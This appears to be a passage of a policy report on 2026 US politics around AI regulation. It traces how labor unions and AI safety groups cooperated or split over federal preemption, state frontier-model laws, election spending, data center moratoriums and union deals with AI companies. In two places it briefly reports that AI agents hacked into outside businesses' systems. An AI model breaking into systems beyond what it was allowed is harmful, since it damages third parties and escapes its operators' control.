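The camps find it harder to write a common list of demands. On the labor side, a letter of April 28, 2026, comes closest. The Economic Policy Institute published the letter and organized it with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The 40 original signers asked Congress to set a baseline of protection "with a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods". They also asked a new House Democratic commission on AI to rely on members who know labor issues.

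Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* confirms that the safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) were among those 40, but the letter doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Although a safety advocate could read its references to polls on "AI safety measures" and to "constantly changing AI risks" as including catastrophic risk, the dangers it describes are discrimination, surveillance and lost livelihoods.

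The safety groups probably gave up little by signing. The letter praises bills on workplace surveillance and labor data without naming any, and it asks for no particular rule on layoffs or algorithmic firing, so employers would find little in it to oppose. That may be why safety groups could sign it, even though none registered support for California's SB 947, which prohibits specific practices.

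Safety groups wrote their own letter to the Senate on September 16, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations, none of them unions, asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They listed other measures that deserved attention, such as whistleblower protection and rules on chatbots for children, but none for workers.

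Unions did not sign the AI safety advocates' September letter, though the advocates had signed the unions' letter in April. Unions may have had no chance to sign, or may have declined because the letter didn't address their members' concerns. The organizers could easily have added a line on layoffs, but apparently didn't need union support enough to do so.

The most balanced text is a letter against the Great American AI Act, dated June 18 in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) and signed by more than 100 organizations. The list in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* includes the AFT, SEIU, the Communications Workers and the public employees' union AFSCME, alongside the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. The AFL-CIO, Encode and ARI are not on the list, though ARI opposed the draft separately.

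The signers argued that nobody can cleanly separate the development of a model from its use. Suppose a state forbids AI systems to give users instructions for building a biological weapon. The developer would have to train the model to refuse, so it could claim that the state was regulating development. A developer could make the same claim about a law against loan algorithms that discriminate by race. Even a weak lawsuit might stop enforcement, because a state attorney general with a small budget may give up a case that would take years.

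If that argument is right, the draft threatened unions too, despite its exception for laws on use. The signers cited state laws on self-driving vehicles and AB 1836, the SAG-AFTRA-sponsored law on replicas of dead performers. They also mentioned chemical and biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The text could include the concerns of both unions and safety groups because those concerns all supported the same request to reject the draft.

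| Letter to Congress | Unions that signed | AI safety groups that signed | Worker protection | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO, June 2025 | All 33 signers | None | Main subject | Not mentioned |
| Economic Policy Institute, April 2026 | AFL-CIO, AFT, SEIU and others | Encode, ARI and later the Future of Life Institute | Main subject | Not mentioned |
| Check My Ads, June 2026 | AFT, SEIU, AFSCME, Communications Workers and others | Alliance for Secure AI | Some examples | Some examples |
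| ARI, September 2026 | None | ARI, Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others | Not mentioned | Main subject |

Two days after the November election, a coalition came closer to combining the positive demands as well. More than 50 groups led by ARI, Encode, Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would support binding AI rules. Bolden writes in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the rules should protect "workers, consumers, and children from advanced AI risks". Workers are listed first, but "advanced AI risks" could equally refer to pathogens or layoffs.

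### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 resemble SB 53, and the Illinois law also requires outside auditors. It is unclear whether either state's labor federation took a position on its state's law. California's federation registered support for SB 53, so it is the only state federation that clearly backed a frontier safety law.

Some national unions did defend all three laws against federal preemption. AFSCME, SEIU and the AFT signed the June 2026 letter, which names the laws and argues that Congress could adopt similar rules without stopping states from going further. Defending an existing law is easier than helping to pass one, since the union doesn't have to use up any goodwill with state legislators.

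The legislators who wrote the laws have also worked together across state lines. On September 3, 2026, lawmakers from the three states wrote to the leading AI companies after reports that AI agents had hacked real businesses. In the letter, they called these incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to reach an agreement that outsiders could verify. According to the California State Senate, this agreement would not replace state or federal law.

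### Unions and safety groups in the 2026 elections

The two camps share another opponent in elections, Leading the Future, which wants federal rules to replace state ones. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give them to candidates. It had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture firm among its largest donors.

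The best-known target of the AI industry's political spending was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* reports that he ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in the summer of 2026, after AI companies had spent millions to defeat him. He later signed the safety groups' September letter and started an advocacy group to influence his party's position on AI. It is unclear what unions did in that race, so his loss is better evidence of the risk of writing a safety law than of whether labor would protect a legislator who wrote one.

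Safety advocates formed their own super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, created them for candidates who favor stricter AI rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Public First Action, the advocacy group tied to these super PACs, sent candidates a questionnaire that covered workforce effects, national security, and whistleblowers. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) also reported on the group's first ad, which supported two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, including one that would write Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. A safety group that wants allies in both parties may have to run such ads, but union leaders fighting that framework would have found this one hard to defend.

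Guardrails Alliance is closer to a standing coalition. Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) described it at its June launch as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions. In *Who we are*, the group claims a "big tent" of union members worried about their jobs, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. In October the group announced $1.2 million in ads against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. In April, Tech Oversight Project had asked Gomez and other Democrats to reject Leading the Future's endorsement (*Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026).

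Its sister organization, Guardrails Action, wrote to candidates the same month. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that it threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who wouldn't commit to safety regulations. Here an organization with ties to labor was pressing for safety rules, roughly the reverse of the April letter, in which safety groups supported labor's demands. It is less clear how far "safety" in this letter meant catastrophic risk, and whether the letter also made demands about jobs.

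A poll that Guardrails Action published in October suggests that the group cares about both job losses and human survival. Guardrails Action and the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI, and about three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten human survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Unlike Blue Rose Research, these pollsters asked the same voters about both issues, so their full data could show how many voters hold both views, but the published totals don't.

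On April 28, the day the labor letter went to Congress, Shuler promised that unions would make AI a major issue in the midterms (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). At the AFL-CIO's June convention, she told Axios that politicians were "either with workers" or "with millionaires".

The results are hard to credit to either camp. HR NEWS cites an Intercept analysis that found the two biggest AI super PAC networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then mostly withdrew. In the general election, Democrats gained control of both houses by wide margins, so a $1.2 million ad campaign would not easily explain a win in any one district. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though many of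 them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

### Would either camp accept preemption in exchange for safety rules?

Congress could offer safety groups strong federal rules on frontier models, ban all state AI laws in return, and give workers nothing. In the invented example, safety groups could win 6 units of safety rules alone, so if they cared only about safety, they would accept an offer of 7 units with no job protection. They would also worry less than usual about their reputation with unions, because after a ban they would no longer need labor's help in state legislatures.

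Union leaders rejected a milder offer, the draft Great American AI Act, which contained safety rules, money for workforce training and a center to study AI's effect on jobs, but no new rights for workers. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no". They said they were echoing the AFL-CIO, and called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense.

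Safety groups also rejected the draft, but some suggested conditions for accepting preemption. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran ads against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Similarly, the unions and other groups behind the June letter wrote that Congress should first offer "far stronger protections" in each area where it would override state laws. A strict federal safety law that overrode only state safety laws could meet that condition without adding any protections for workers.

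The FRONTIER Act is close to such a law. Its sponsors took it from the commerce-focused parts of the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, describes rules on catastrophic risk and a single national standard but no worker protections. Narrowing the preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

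Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction", although he said important issues remained. Lori Trahan's office included his comment in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, along with Anton Leicht's view that the bill was "actually worth going for", but quoted no unions. Praise from Fathom, which had sponsored SB 813, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute should carry less weight because both groups promote outside auditing, which the bill would require.

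ARI was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the new system of private auditors would take years to build. He also objected that developers could still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. He worried that courts might apply preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers, but he did not ask for anything for workers.

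The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws like SB 947 in force, so none of this amounts to a betrayal. In their September letter, Encode and ARI both opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and neither has publicly said it would accept a ban on state worker protections. But no safety group appears to have made worker protections a condition of its support for a federal bill. It is unclear whether the unions that rejected the June draft would fight a bill that leaves their own state laws alone. If Trahan's floor replaces the July version, stricter state safety laws would also survive, and unions and safety groups would lose much of their shared reason to oppose the bill.

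## Data centers and company partnerships: where unions divide

Unions could oppose the Great American AI Act together because none of them stood to lose work if Congress rejected it. A halt to data center construction, however, would immediately put electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers out of work. It might also slow AI development, as some safety advocates want, and delay the automation of other workers' jobs, because developers need data centers to train and run their models. By late 2026 two unions had endorsed a national halt, while several others had joined OpenAI in a lobbying group to prevent state and local halts.

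### Sanders's proposed construction halt

Senator Sanders called for a national halt in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). On March 25, 2026, he introduced a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would forbid companies to start new AI data centers, continue work on half-built ones or upgrade existing ones. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

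The halt has no end date. Congress would have to end it expressly, after passing one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, and need the consent of the communities they affect;
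- new data centers create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that cover a whole construction project.

To discourage developers from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Sanders relied on safety advocates' arguments much more openly than the unions did in their letters to Congress. His bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors. An earlier announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), listed "the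 future of humanity" among the things at stake. The corresponding passage in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead.

AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either house. Both versions will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

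A construction halt is a crude way to prevent a catastrophe. Existing data centers would keep running, and a developer could train a more dangerous model on them by giving less computing power to its customers. Requiring federal approval before a model is released would address the danger more directly, but the bill only makes that requirement a condition for ending the halt. The halt is meant to make AI companies want such a law passed quickly, but it would put the same pressure on construction workers, who can't meet the condition for ending it.

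### Who stood with Sanders in April 2026

Several union leaders appeared with Sanders at a press conference in April 2026 while he was campaigning for the halt. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", Axios reported. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits" and that the working class had to get its fair share. At the same event, Randi Weingarten appealed to keep people, not chatbots, in charge of society.

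Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two of the union leaders there, from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly supported a slowdown. Futurism, by contrast, described "a united opposition" that renewed Sanders's call for a pause. Weingarten told reporters the next month, "We did not call for the moratorium." She said the AFT wanted safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO on the rest.

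| Union or federation | Position on a construction halt | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed Sanders's bill | Hospitals that use AI to cut staff and monitor nurses |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorsed Sanders's bill | Universities' large contracts with AI firms |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown, no formal endorsement | Surveillance and job loss |
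| AFSCME | Asks its affiliates to consider state and local halts | Water, electricity bills and tax breaks |
| AFT | Does not support a halt | Safeguards on AI |
| AFL-CIO | Asks for conditions on construction | Union labor, and companies paying for energy and water |
| Electrical workers, plumbers and pipefitters, and other building trades | Campaign against halts | Construction jobs |

The nurses' reasons come closest to linking data centers with AI itself. In a fact sheet on the bill, National Nurses United (2026) wrote that at least 15 hospital systems use Palantir software, in some cases to automate staffing and scheduling. Stopping a new data center would not remove that software from hospitals, so the nurses' support for the bill makes more sense as a way to force Congress to regulate.

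AFSCME gave quite different reasons in its resolution *Data Centers* (2026), which delegates approved in August. The resolution discusses water, noise, pollution and lost tax revenue. It mentions AI only as a cause of the building boom and does not mention layoffs or catastrophic risk.

### What the building trades would lose

Data centers have become the largest source of work for some construction unions. An official of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data center work took up at least 40 percent of members' hours, according to AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026). The estimate for an electricians' local around Washington, D.C., was at least half. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was putting together a class of more than 200.

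North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions, expects construction of the Stargate data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to its announcement, *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*.

Far fewer people work at a data center once it opens than build it. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) cites Food & Water Watch's count of 23,000 permanent data center jobs nationwide in 2024. Food & Water Watch opposes data centers, so it has some reason to prefer a low number. If the count is roughly right, ten projects the size of the one in Michigan would employ more people during construction than all the country's data centers employed permanently that year.

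The building trades don't accept that this makes the jobs worthless. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," the head of Maine's building trades council said in Plautz (2026), *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, told Fox Business that data centers will also need regular upgrades (*Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America's AI infrastructure boom*). The Maine official is right about how construction workers earn a living, but his argument depends on new projects following the current ones. If the boom ends, a local that has doubled its apprentice classes will have many new members looking for work.

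Nationally, data centers are a smaller part of construction than the local figures suggest. Bloomberg Law, citing the Census Bureau, put them at 2.3 percent of all construction spending. Plautz's figure of nearly 30 percent probably refers to a narrower category of building. The share of the work that goes to union members is also unclear. A contractors' association told AP that it is probably about a third, as in other commercial construction.

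Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters' union, told AP that if his union opposed construction, "the data centers would still be getting built". This is a good argument against a union boycott, since nonunion contractors would take the work, but a weaker one against Sanders's bill, which would stop those contractors too.

### What unions did in the states

Construction unions have had more success opposing data center bills than most unions have had promoting their own AI bills. According to Plautz, their opposition helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026. In Maine, unions withdrew their support for a bill to study possible restrictions after legislators added a temporary ban, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

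In Colorado, adding a concession for unions failed to win their support for a bill restricting data centers. State Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, proposed clean energy requirements and other restrictions, then added tax incentives for some projects when unions objected. A labor coalition that includes the AFL-CIO still opposed the bill, arguing that it could push construction into Wyoming, and Kipp withdrew it. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz. Sanders's clause on union jobs has the same problem on a larger scale, because it would help construction workers only after the halt ended.

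Unions have supported regulation that they helped to write. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, worked with union leaders on proposed standards that would require prevailing wages, workforce training plans and at least 200 construction jobs per project. Yandle's bootlegger fits the building trades here much better than it fits the unions that backed SB 1047, because the standards would materially benefit the unions that helped draft them. But the building trades are open about that benefit, so they don't need a Baptist's moral argument to hide it.

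### The AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention

The AFL-CIO had to decide on a common position at its convention in Minneapolis from June 7 to 10. A few weeks earlier, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) had asked all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction. Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, which had endorsed such a ban, told the convention that promises about workplace technology had come from "billionaires with no interest in our well-being", Axios reported.

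Delegates easily passed a resolution that called on elected leaders to choose between "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost" and working people. Its demands avoided the dispute between unions; according to Bloomberg Law, they were union labor on data centers, payment by technology companies of their share of energy and water costs, and more safeguards on AI at work. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists AI goals similar to the federation's 2025 principles and does not include a limit on construction.

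Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and discuss how AI affects each sector. Shuler had argued in April that the choice between jobs and communities was false because policies could benefit both. She is right about water and electricity bills, which a company can pay, but paying them doesn't address the concern of workers who expect the finished data center to run the software that replaces them.

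The AFL-CIO doesn't represent every union in the dispute. "There is no single voice for labor," Arthur Wheaton, a labor researcher at Cornell, told Bomey (2026) for *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. Bomey reports that the Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, are fighting to keep a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and driverless trucks.

### The alliance between builders and AI companies

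The building trades went further and allied with the companies. The American Infrastructure Alliance started in late September 2026 with backing from OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists five unions among the alliance's members: the IBEW, the plumbers and pipefitters, the sheet metal workers, the insulators and the Iron Workers. The group is campaigning in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, where it hopes to persuade officials to regulate data centers in 2027 rather than ban them.

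The alliance wants large electricity users to pay their own costs, new sites to meet clear environmental standards, and companies to make enforceable commitments on water and community benefits. None of these proposals concerns the AI models that run in the data centers.

Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails for Indiana data* (2026) describes a poll that the alliance paid for. Support for more data centers in Indiana rose from 19 to 44 percent, still short of a majority, when the questions included the alliance's rules. Many of the people who had objected over bills and water supported more data centers under those rules.

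The Iron Workers' California district council had backed state regulation of OpenAI's models through both SB 1047, which the company opposed, and SB 53. The union then joined OpenAI to protect the construction of its data centers. These positions are compatible because testing models for biological weapons risks doesn't reduce ironworkers' pay.

### The Keystone XL precedent

The earlier dispute over the Keystone XL pipeline suggests what this kind of split can do to an alliance. The proposed pipeline would have carried crude oil from Alberta to Nebraska, on the way to Gulf Coast refineries. The Laborers, the Teamsters, the Operating Engineers and the plumbers and pipefitters wanted the construction work. The Transport Workers Union and the Amalgamated Transit Union, whose members mostly run buses and trains, opposed the pipeline in 2011, and National Nurses United later did too. As with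 a data center, building the pipeline would have created far more jobs than running it. In 2014, the State Department estimated about 3,900 construction jobs over one year and about 50 jobs once the pipeline was running.

In January 2012 the Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, because some of the alliance's other members had opposed the Keystone XL pipeline. The coalition survived, but without one of the largest construction unions. In 2013 the AFL-CIO endorsed pipeline construction in general without naming Keystone XL, which allowed each side to stay in the federation. President Biden revoked the pipeline's permit in 2021.

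The federation later found climate policies that its members could support together. At its 2022 convention, it passed a resolution on "Climate Change, Energy and Union Jobs", which asked for more investment in cutting emissions, according to the Labor Network for Sustainability. Such investment creates work for the unions that a ban would hurt. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that AI may be harder to handle because "the actual technology is the threat".

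Unions and AI safety advocates have no long-standing coalition like the BlueGreen Alliance that a union could damage by leaving. But a building trades council fighting a safety group over a halt to data center construction has little reason to endorse that group's next bill on testing.

### Partnerships with AI companies

Some unions also receive money or help from the companies they want to regulate. In December 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership on AI. Microsoft promised to keep labor leaders informed about the technology, listen to workers while developing it, and work with the federation on training policy. It also offered AFL-CIO unions a neutrality framework, under which it would not fight employees who wanted to organize. In return, Microsoft could hear objections early and show politicians that it had labor's cooperation.

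The AFT announced a larger arrangement in July 2025, in which Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for a National Academy for AI Instruction that would offer teachers free training. Microsoft gave more than half of the money. The arrangement provided a training program that the union could not easily have paid for itself, and it gave the companies access to the people who decide how schools use AI.

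The obvious criticism is that a union can't be trusted to confront its donors. Futurism reminded readers of the $23 million when it covered Weingarten's April speech. The union defends the academy by arguing that AI will reach classrooms anyway, so teachers should learn to use it and help set the rules. This argument supports training teachers but doesn't explain why AI developers should pay for it.

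The companies' money has not silenced union leaders. Shuler campaigned in Sacramento in February and attacked the AI race in April, both more than two years after the Microsoft deal. Weingarten called for a pause on the most dangerous frontier systems more than a year after the academy's launch. She did decline to support the construction halt, which the AFT's own affiliate, the professors' association, had endorsed. The donations may have influenced that choice, but loyalty to the building trades explains it at least as well and is the reason she came closest to giving.

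The building trades' partnerships fit their political positions more closely. NABTU and OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to work together on training, labor standards, "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build), according to NABTU (2026). The deal included $1.5 million from OpenAI for training and recruitment, as GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth* reports. The construction unions and their contractors already spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, so a contribution of less than a tenth of one percent of that can hardly have changed their minds. Construction contracts are worth far more to them than this money or the free AI courses that Microsoft offered construction workers (Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026).

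### What a labor federation can endorse

A federation tends to endorse positions that none of its large members opposes. The AFL-CIO can pass a resolution over a union's objections, but that union can then lobby against it, withhold its effort or leave the federation. The June resolution followed this pattern, and so did Weingarten when she deferred to the federation.

Because unions divide over data centers, safety advocates have more reason to seek audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection than limits on construction. Such rules don't take work away from any large union, which helps explain why unions could support SB 53. A safety group that seeks a construction halt is asking the federation to choose between its member unions, and the federation will probably issue a statement about guardrails instead.

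Disclosure rules for data centers may also be achievable. AFSCME wants developers to report a site's expected power and water use before approval and to publish regular reports afterwards. A resolution written for Washington State's labor federation, WSLC (2026), would require operators that receive tax incentives to report their progress toward the resolution's goals, and would also expand incentives for construction. A safety group could ask legislators to make these disclosures include each site's computing power and whether a developer uses it to train frontier models. This would help regulators know where the most dangerous training could take place, without preventing construction. Unions have not asked for this information, but they would have little reason to object.

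Advocates who still want a halt can seek support outside the federation's consensus, for instance from the nurses or AFSCME locals. But many of those allies would be fighting over water, noise and electricity bills. A developer that agreed to pay those costs could satisfy them and still train the same model.
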